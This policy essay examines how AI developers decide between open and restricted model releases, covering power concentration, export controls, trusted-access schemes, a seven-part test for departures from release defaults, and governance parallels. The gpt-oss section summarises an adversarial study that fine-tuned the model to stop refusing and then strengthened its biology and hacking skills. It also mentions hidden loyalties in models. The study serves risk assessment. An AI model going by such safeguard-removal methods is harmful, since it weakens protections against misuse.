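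Restricting access can give one group sole use of a powerful model. Keeping a model for the developer's own staff best prevents misuse by outsiders, but it is the most worrying release option if the concern is concentrated power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, along with rules against using AI for coups and checks for hidden loyalties. This doesn't go as far as publishing the weights. If Congress, the courts' technical staff and several agencies could all use the strongest model, no single group would have it to itself, and criminals still wouldn't have it.

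Open weights would end a group's sole access only once open models had caught up, and plotters with a lead of several months might not need longer. They would let outsiders examine a model for hidden loyalties in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, though outsiders could still miss a well-hidden one. Open weights wouldn't equalise computing power, so a government with a hundred thousand chips could still run far more copies of the same model than its opponents could.

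Openness can also give more power to people who are already powerful. A company that hosts its model can refuse a government's request or close the account, whereas a government with its own copy can train the model to stop refusing. AI Frontiers, which argues for openness, concedes that closed access lets American firms suspend unauthorised users such as the Chinese military. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that models Meta published were put to military use even though their licence prohibited it. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an older report from a US government agency, warned that rival countries could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". American agencies can do the same. The Atlantic Council reports that Palantir and Nvidia have announced a system in which agencies run open-weight models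 themselves and own the resulting weights.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will train the strongest model itself, and neither open nor restricted release in the United States would rule this out. If he is right, openness matters mainly for weaker states and for armies that would otherwise have to buy access.

Webster explains why free access to strong models hasn't given Chinese citizens much power over their government. A dissident might use a private model to translate or edit a leaflet, but would still have to distribute it, and anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people online has to pass several identity checks on platforms the state watches. Chinese developers also build some political discipline into the weights before release, and few individuals could afford the hardware for the best models. Webster thinks officials are probably right to feel secure.

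### Dependence between countries

The June shutdown showed foreign customers that a government they had no vote in could cut off their access to AI. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the UK then began assessing how much losing access to American models would harm its businesses and security. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by turning to Chinese models.

Emily Weinstein, of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns of the opposite danger in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), that poorer countries could end up reliant on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. She calls this a "Huawei model on steroids", after the Chinese company that equipped many of the world's phone networks. Washington could stop Fable 5 within days, whereas Beijing can't remove Kimi K3 from a computer in Nairobi. But Beijing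 can withhold the next model, and the old one becomes less valuable as others improve.

Beijing has begun preparing to restrict access to its AI models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. One option was to bar public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control list. CNAS treats the proposal as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

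ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need an export licence if it crossed any one of three thresholds:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached even a quarter of this.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or how much people use it. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

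The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would cover only models trained on "important data", a broad legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports the ministry's reason, that malicious groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave much the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

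Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft controls would not stop foreigners from using Chinese AI through websites and apps. If Beijing refused licences for weights, foreign customers would have to send their data to a hosted service and accept the risk of being cut off, as they did with American companies. For now this is only a possibility, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro during the public consultation, which ran until 15 November. But companies had to register covered exports from the day of the announcement, so the government has already started collecting the information it would need to restrict them. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is showing that it can.

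European governments are looking for a source of AI other than the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Mistral, the leading European developer, was 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems and charged more per token. The EU had 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, against roughly 75% for the United States. The centre therefore wants the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, but not to require open models where closed ones are clearly better. It also wants spending on defences against models that Europe doesn't control. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's work, including Danish, Bulgarian and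 Polish ones. The UK has a £500 million fund for sovereign AI and a £1.1 billion hardware plan.

These plans would reduce dependence on any one foreign government, but not on foreign chips. A country that can run its own copy of an old model can keep its hospitals' software working through a dispute, but it can't train a replacement without computing power.

### Who picks the trusted users

Trusted access creates the same dependence on a smaller scale within a country, because the developer decides who gets access, sometimes with the government's approval. These decisions affect competition as well as security.

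JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its systems, while a smaller bank without access had to use weaker tools. A security company with access can also sell its customers a better service than a start-up without it, even if the start-up has better engineers.

People left out have few ways to object. An organisation that nobody invited to Glasswing has no rejection to contest, and OpenAI allows no appeal against a failed identity check. Rejected applicants can complain in public, try another provider or download an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 made open-weight models a serious alternative for some security work in the autumn. Open weights therefore help protect even people who never use them from unfair exclusion, because a provider that turns away too many legitimate customers will lose those customers.

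For models with no open equivalent, the Centre for Future Generations suggests granting downloads to vetted researchers, as some biomedical databases do. One of its examples is dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic studies, where committees of government staff rather than the scientists who supplied the data decide on applications. A similar scheme for AI would separate the decision from the company's commercial interests. It would also need a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a second reviewer who could overturn a refusal. Committees are slow, though, so a hospital that might need the model during an attack would have to apply, and if necessary appeal, beforehand.

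## Justifying a departure from the default

A developer's default is what it does with its models unless it has a special reason to act differently. Others rely on that default. A hospital that applies for access to a model before it needs one, for example, is counting on the rules staying the same. A departure is a decision that goes against the decision-maker's own stated default, as when a developer that usually publishes its models holds one back, or one that usually keeps its weights private publishes them.

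Nobody can write a default that suits every future model, so a sensible one leaves room for exceptions. But customers, rivals and officials learn from each exception what to expect next time. After enough exceptions they stop planning around the default, even if the developer keeps restating it.

### Rules and discretion

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it declares that it won't pay for flood defences. People expect it to give in once there are enough houses, because protecting them will then be the best choice. So they build, and the government pays. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

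Kydland and Prescott argued that even a well-informed, honest government that makes the best choice at every moment can do worse than one that has limited its own future choices, because people act on what they expect it to do later.

Customers of an AI developer are in a similar position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity must spend 10 to adapt its work to a hosted model and will gain 15 if it keeps its access. If p is the chance that it loses access before seeing any benefit, its expected gain is

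15 × (1 − p) − 10

which is positive only if p is below one third. If the charity thinks the risk is higher than that, it won't adapt its work at all, although nobody has cut it off. A developer considering one departure will count the harm prevented and the trouble caused to current customers. It will probably overlook the rise in p for everyone else. A series of departures, each sensible in itself, can therefore leave a default that few people rely on.

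Cautious defaults weaken too. A developer may promise to release nothing until its safeguards pass a certain test. Once it has paid for the model and a rival is about to launch, the promise looks harder to keep than it did at first. Rivals who expect the developer to break its promise have less reason to wait.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that rules should be simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker breaks one, and slow to change except in emergencies.

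The opposing case is that a fixed rule fails when the facts behind it change. Milton Friedman wanted central banks to increase the money supply at a constant rate. In the 1980s the relationship between money and spending became unreliable, and the US Federal Reserve gradually stopped relying on it to set policy. A bank that had bound itself to Friedman's rule would have had to keep following it. In AI, the facts can change within months. A developer that had based a permanent rule on Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding on software flaws would have had the same problem by April 2026.

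Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible if the fixed rule governs how to make exceptions. The decision-maker can still respond to a surprising model, but must do so in a way that other people can follow and predict.

### A test with seven parts

Seven conditions make a departure less likely to wear away the default.

1. **A stated default.** Unless the developer has written down what it normally does, nobody can tell a departure from ordinary practice.
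2. **A specific trigger.** The decision-maker names the fact that led to the departure, precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether the next model would lead to one too. "Security concerns" is too vague. "The model can write working attacks on fully updated browsers" would do.
3. **Checkable evidence.** Someone outside the organisation can test the claim. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a few independent experts can examine it privately.
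4. **No milder option.** The decision-maker explains why a smaller departure wouldn't be enough, such as blocking one kind of request instead of withholding the whole model.
5. **A named decision-maker.** People who lose by the decision need to know whom to ask and whom to blame.
6. **An end date or exit condition.** Without one, a departure can become the new default simply because nobody gets round to ending it.
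7. **A later review.** Someone compares what the decision-maker feared with what happened, and publishes the result.

In an emergency, a decision-maker might reasonably gather some of the evidence after acting, but on the first day it can still state who made the decision, what triggered it and when it will end.

The seven conditions test whether other people could find out if a departure was right, and whether they could predict the next decision. Meeting all seven wouldn't prove that the departure was right, because even a well-documented decision can rest on a mistaken fear. A secretive decision that fails the test can also prevent a disaster.

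### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text in a convincing style, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has almost 1,900 times as many.

OpenAI's default in 2018 was to publish most of its research, but in its charter that year it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. In an early example, it released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

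OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and gave outside research groups early access to study misuse. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had also stopped achieving much, because in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It took others about six months to catch up, and OpenAI held the full model back for nine.

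OpenAI has since moved away from this reasoning. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to expect very powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it practised for that moment by treating early systems such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

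The lack of GPT-2 misuse in 2019 doesn't prove that an immediate release would have been harmless, because the early versions were weaker and few people had the full model. But no dramatic misuse followed the full release either. OpenAI was worried about the right kinds of misuse, which later models have made much easier, but GPT-2 was too weak to help much with them.

### gpt-oss, 2025

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. Keeping weights private had become its normal practice, so the release was a departure towards openness that the company could not reverse.

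The company therefore had to estimate the harm in advance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the "High" level of the company's risk framework in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The second is whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

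In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker. They assumed a skilled group with good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, which could alter a finished model but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

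OpenAI compared the altered models with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High, and with the best open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four separate tests and found the altered model about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model that could also browse the web.

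The hacking results were weaker. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and in simulated networks neither model completed an attack without hints. Extra training made little difference. The altered model's mistakes were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker searching source code in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

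OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier, and that the added risk was small. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached the High capability level. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models looked weaker than they would be if an attacker retrained them, and gpt-oss looked like a bigger advance than it was. But the training material was limited and the tools were simple, so a determined group might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the original training data, yet the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini,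 which had no such reduction. A partial cut like this apparently protects much less than the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Wallace and colleagues also describe how a default can gradually weaken even when every decision looks reasonable. If each open release adds only a little to the best open model before it, each can pass a test of marginal risk while the series reaches a dangerous level. For example, if every release were 5% more capable than the last, fifteen releases would double the starting level, though no single step would look significant. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well as the increase from each release.

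A release of model weights cannot be given an end date, so it requires better evidence beforehand than a hosted model does. The decision can still be reviewed later, but Wallace and colleagues set no date for comparing their estimate with what people did with gpt-oss.

### GPT-5.6, June 2026

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it stated its default: "We believe in broad access". At the US government's request, however, it first released all three versions to a small group of partners.

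Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed earlier that month, called for a voluntary testing scheme, but agencies hadn't yet built it.

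OpenAI had already published a threshold that could have served as a trigger, and GPT-5.6 Sol was below it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, OpenAI found that the model could identify flaws and some components of an attack but didn't assemble a complete working one by itself. OpenAI also said that no threshold captures every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one of its own reasons for releasing in phases. The government's comparison with Mythos Preview had some basis, because Sol was competitive with that model on ExploitBench. But the term "Mythos-like" came from an anonymous source, and a developer planning its next launch can't tell from it what score would lead to another request.

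About 20 companies took part at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government approved each of them, and that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each company. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe OpenAI sending names and the government giving feedback. A security firm left off the list couldn't have known whether OpenAI hadn't proposed it or an official had objected.

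No one publicly explained why a milder limit wouldn't be enough, either. The restriction covered Luna, the small and cheap version, as well as Sol. OpenAI could also have released the models to everyone while blocking the riskiest requests, or released them to the defenders it had already verified through its security programme.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short-term limit as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI probably also expected that refusing would leave it worse off.

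The limit ended roughly on schedule, so any danger the preview may have revealed wasn't enough to stop the launch. Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that the models became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and Quartz (2026) adds that the administration had approved the release.

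The limit lasted only thirteen days, and the extra testing may have justified it. The precedent is more troubling. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Calling the limit temporary was useful because it told customers that OpenAI's old default still stood. But GPT-6 Astra's launch in September was staged too, and customers who have seen two staged launches in a row, whatever the reasons, will reasonably plan for a third.

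### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography researchers normally publish the weaknesses they find, and Anthropic had followed this practice. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that the company published in July, both found by Claude Mythos. One was against HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard, and its developers withdrew it the next day.

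In November Anthropic briefly delayed publishing new results instead of keeping them secret. The results concerned lattice problems, the mathematics behind some "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The reviewers' report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the main attack needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the current standards. The attack posed no practical danger, so there was little reason to withhold it.

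The companies have kept other findings secret, and these concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks of this kind.

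They didn't name the affected systems, although they said that the US post-quantum standards were safe. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, as quoted in Ma (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. RSA and elliptic curves protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments. Prince had received a briefing but couldn't share the details. The details are therefore secret from the public and most cryptographers, while officials and some large companies know at least something about the findings.

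The companies look for weaknesses early to give defenders time. Replacing cryptography is slow, and even these two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies described no "immediate and widespread" threat. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but some time away. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

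Few people object to keeping the methods secret for a while. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The timing of the public warning is harder to defend. According to VandeHei, the laboratories and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, and the NSA issued its warning on 2 December. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Anything people sent over the old systems in the meantime may become readable once someone else finds the weaknesses.

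Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a milder option. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*, he argued that if a discovery is too dangerous to publish, researchers should at least name the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem. The drawback is that a rival that learns which algorithm is weak knows where to direct its computing power. But anyone could guess the algorithms after Prince's post, so the companies' silence about them protected very little.

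Secrecy also allowed rumours to spread. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi dates the speculation to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly withholding major discoveries. One critic blamed Anthropic's delay in publishing the lattice papers for "unnecessary panic". thezvi replies that people who concluded there was nothing to worry about were wrong, because the more serious findings also existed.

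The same account describes a way to make secret evidence checkable later. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had seen or heard about the lattice paper in advance, posted a hash of its title, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. A hash is hard to reverse, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess. Hoskinson hadn't added random characters to the title, and somebody recovered it by the next morning. If the two companies published a hash of their full findings with random characters added, it would reveal nothing now. When they later released the findings and the random characters, anyone could confirm that the companies hadn't altered the findings. Until then, independent cryptographers could examine the work in private, as they did with the lattice papers.

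### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the laboratories to pause their search for encryption flaws, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. He adds that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, and Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* interprets their statement as confirmation that they are continuing.

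*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) separates caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants laboratories to report dangerous findings responsibly and allow time for repairs. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave less reason to trust it. Blaze (2026), another cryptographer, agrees: "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

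Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed beside the article, but her argument is strong if adversaries will make the same discoveries anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can too. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft, because a laboratory that keeps searching produces methods that a spy could steal months before a rival would have found them, and cryptography takes years to replace. If the laboratories can keep the findings secure, continuing is the better choice, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first. If they can't, the NSA's request is more justified than Goldwasser allows. The two companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but outsiders can't judge whether it is enough.

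### Which parts are most often missing

The marks below are judgements, and some could reasonably go up or down a step.

| Part of the test | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Cryptography (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated default | Yes: publish most research | Partly: a practice more than a rule | Yes: broad access | Partly: publishing is normal in the field |
| Specific trigger | Partly: kinds of misuse, no level of ability | Yes: the High level | No: "Mythos-like", from an unnamed source | Yes: a weakness in systems in use |
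| Checkable evidence | Partly: outside groups had the model | Yes: published tests that others can repeat | Partly: OpenAI's scores, but not the government's reasons | No, except for officials |
| No milder option | Partly: smaller versions came out first | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: shown for the methods, not for the names |
| Named decision-maker | Yes: OpenAI | Yes: OpenAI | Partly: unclear who approved partners | Partly: companies "in close consultation" with government |
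| End date or exit condition | Partly: a public discussion after six months | Impossible | Partly: "in the coming weeks" | No |
| Later review | Yes: reports in August and November | No date set | None promised | None promised |

The four decision-makers' justifications were weakest on smaller departures, end dates and later review. None of the four fully showed that a smaller departure from the default would fail, and none gave a firm end date. Only OpenAI, in 2019, reported on what had happened since its decision. A developer risks little by stating a default, but a review might show that the developer was wrong, and an end date might arrive at an awkward time.

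The two departures that involved the US government each get only one clear "yes", while the two decisions OpenAI made alone each get three. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and secrecy is easier to justify for broken cryptography than for a model that writes text. But the government's involvement made it harder for outsiders to see who had decided what.

The missing parts would take little work to add. Anthropic set itself a deadline for its public report on Project Glasswing. Anthropic and OpenAI could commit to publishing their cryptographic methods once a stated share of web traffic has moved to the new standards. The White House could say what test result leads it to ask for a limited launch. OpenAI could check whether any of the most capable altered copies of gpt-oss that people have posted since August 2025 has passed the ceiling it estimated before the release.

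## What published reasons constrain and what they do not

In April 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The promise commits the company to disclosing changes and the reasons for them. It does not limit how far a change can go, or require OpenAI to announce a change in advance or get anyone's consent.

The promise also covers only the principles. OpenAI can hold back a model or remove people from its security programme without changing any principle, so the promise doesn't require it to explain those decisions. OpenAI has made a similar promise about politics. It hasn't given money to super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and says it will be transparent if its approach changes. People who worry about the company's political influence can expect to hear about a donation but have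 no assurance that OpenAI won't make one.

The April text was itself an early test of the promise, and OpenAI did poorly on it. Euronews (2026) compares the text with OpenAI's 2018 charter and quotes the charter's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. (OpenAI uses this term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The April text includes neither commitment, and Altman doesn't mention the charter in it, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still holds itself to these commitments.

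### Reasons and binding limits

A limit is binding if the decision-maker can't lift it alone and someone else can enforce it. A decision can come with published reasons, a binding limit, both or neither.

| | Limit not binding | Limit binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons published** | Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, February 2026 | The Italian data protection authority's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 |
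| **No reasons published** | OpenAI's rejection of people who fail its identity check | The US government's approval of each partner for GPT-5.6, June 2026 |

The Italian authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. It couldn't ignore the order, but it knew from the authority's objections what it had to fix.

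The GPT-5.6 limit was binding more in practice than in law, because OpenAI had agreed to the government's request. OpenAI gives no reasons either to people who fail its identity check, but it could change that rule at any time. Anthropic explained its rewrite at length, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

### How an explanation can constrain a company

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a company withholds a model because it can write working attacks on web browsers, people will expect the company to withhold the next model that can do the same. If the company doesn't, critics can ask what has changed. Anyone can similarly compare OpenAI's April objection to central gatekeeping with its later access rules.

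Reasons also set precedents for other companies. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy in 2023. A precedent can also weaken commitments. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, partly because of competition. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow.

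Publishing a commitment makes it harder to drop quietly, because critics have the old text. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic abandoned commitments including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The expected damage to its reputation wasn't enough to stop it. Readers had more success on a smaller point. They noticed that Anthropic's new threshold for AI speeding up AI research could mean either that progress had doubled or that researchers' productivity had, and Anthropic clarified the wording five weeks later.

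A simple inequality helps to explain when a duty to give reasons will discourage a departure. Let G be what the company gains from the departure, p the chance that critics can show its explanation is poor, and C what the company would then lose. The duty discourages the departure only if

p × C > G

Suppose a company would gain 10 by going ahead and lose 50 if critics exposed it. The chance of exposure must then be higher than 20% to deter the company. If it would lose only 5, it would go ahead even if exposure were certain.

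Vague standards make it harder to show that a company has broken its own rules. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can release a model with dangerous abilities once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". The framework says such assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. For almost any release, critics would find it hard to show that the company had broken this rule.

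Published reasons constrain a developer less when outsiders can't check the facts behind them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders have no easy way to find out which account is right.

C may also be very small. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, welcomes the April principles because regulators and users can measure later decisions against them, but doubts that OpenAI will be the one to enforce them. A ChatGPT user who finds OpenAI's reasons unconvincing can complain or cancel, and a single cancellation costs OpenAI almost nothing.

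### Comply or explain

British companies have been explaining departures from a published standard for more than thirty years. In 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, set up after a series of corporate failures, proposed a code of good practice for company boards. Companies could either follow the code or say where they hadn't and why. Many other countries have copied this approach, known as "comply or explain".

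The current UK Corporate Governance Code contains broad principles, which companies must apply, and more specific provisions, which they can depart from if they explain why. For example, Provision 9 calls for the chair of the board to be independent when appointed. Stock market rules require listed companies to report on how they have followed the code, so a company can't depart from a provision without saying so. The Financial Reporting Council maintains the code, but shareholders judge the explanations and can vote against directors if they are dissatisfied. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, often bases its recommendations on how convincing a company's explanation is.

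The explanations have often been poor. The economists Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance was rising, but that companies often gave standard explanations when they departed from the code. In 2011 the European Commission reported on a study of codes across the EU, which found that companies failed to adequately explain more than 60% of their departures from recommendations.

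One reason is that nobody had laid down what an explanation must contain. In *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan (2015) had to draw up their own list of seven characteristics to judge explanations from Britain's 350 largest listed companies. Guidance has improved since. In *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), the FRC asks companies to set out the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks, say when they expect to comply again and write so that readers can understand. These elements overlap with the seven-part test for departures, although the FRC lets companies decide how much each one matters in their case.

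Provision 9 has consistently been among the provisions companies depart from most often, and the FRC still finds many of the explanations vague. One company wrote that it was keeping its chairman to retain their skills and experience. The FRC would expect it to say why a new, independent chair couldn't offer the same skills or better ones. The FRC also found several companies that claimed full compliance but had departed from the code without disclosing it.

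Investors are often suspicious of departures, so companies have a motive to hide them. FRC (2026) says this leads companies to declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and to fill their reports with boilerplate. FRC's 2020 review had already found that companies preferred "tick-box compliance" to good reporting, according to *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (FRC, 2021). Other investors do too little. Board Agenda says the system depends on large investors speaking up, and that there is "ample evidence that they don't".

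British companies at least have to report against a code that somebody else wrote, and their shareholders can vote. An AI developer writes its own safety policy, its users have no vote, and it decides when to explain a change unless a law requires otherwise.

The British experience also suggests that if critics attack every amendment to an AI company's policies equally, however well the company explains it, companies will learn to write policies so vague that they never need amending. Critics would do better to save their harshest attacks for poor explanations and undisclosed departures from policy.

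### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks are the closest thing they have to such a code. Anthropic's original policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

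The biggest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

The company gives several reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the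 protections it had planned might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic now makes two promises to delay its most advanced models, and both depend on its rivals. They apply only to models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

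- If Anthropic has such a model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
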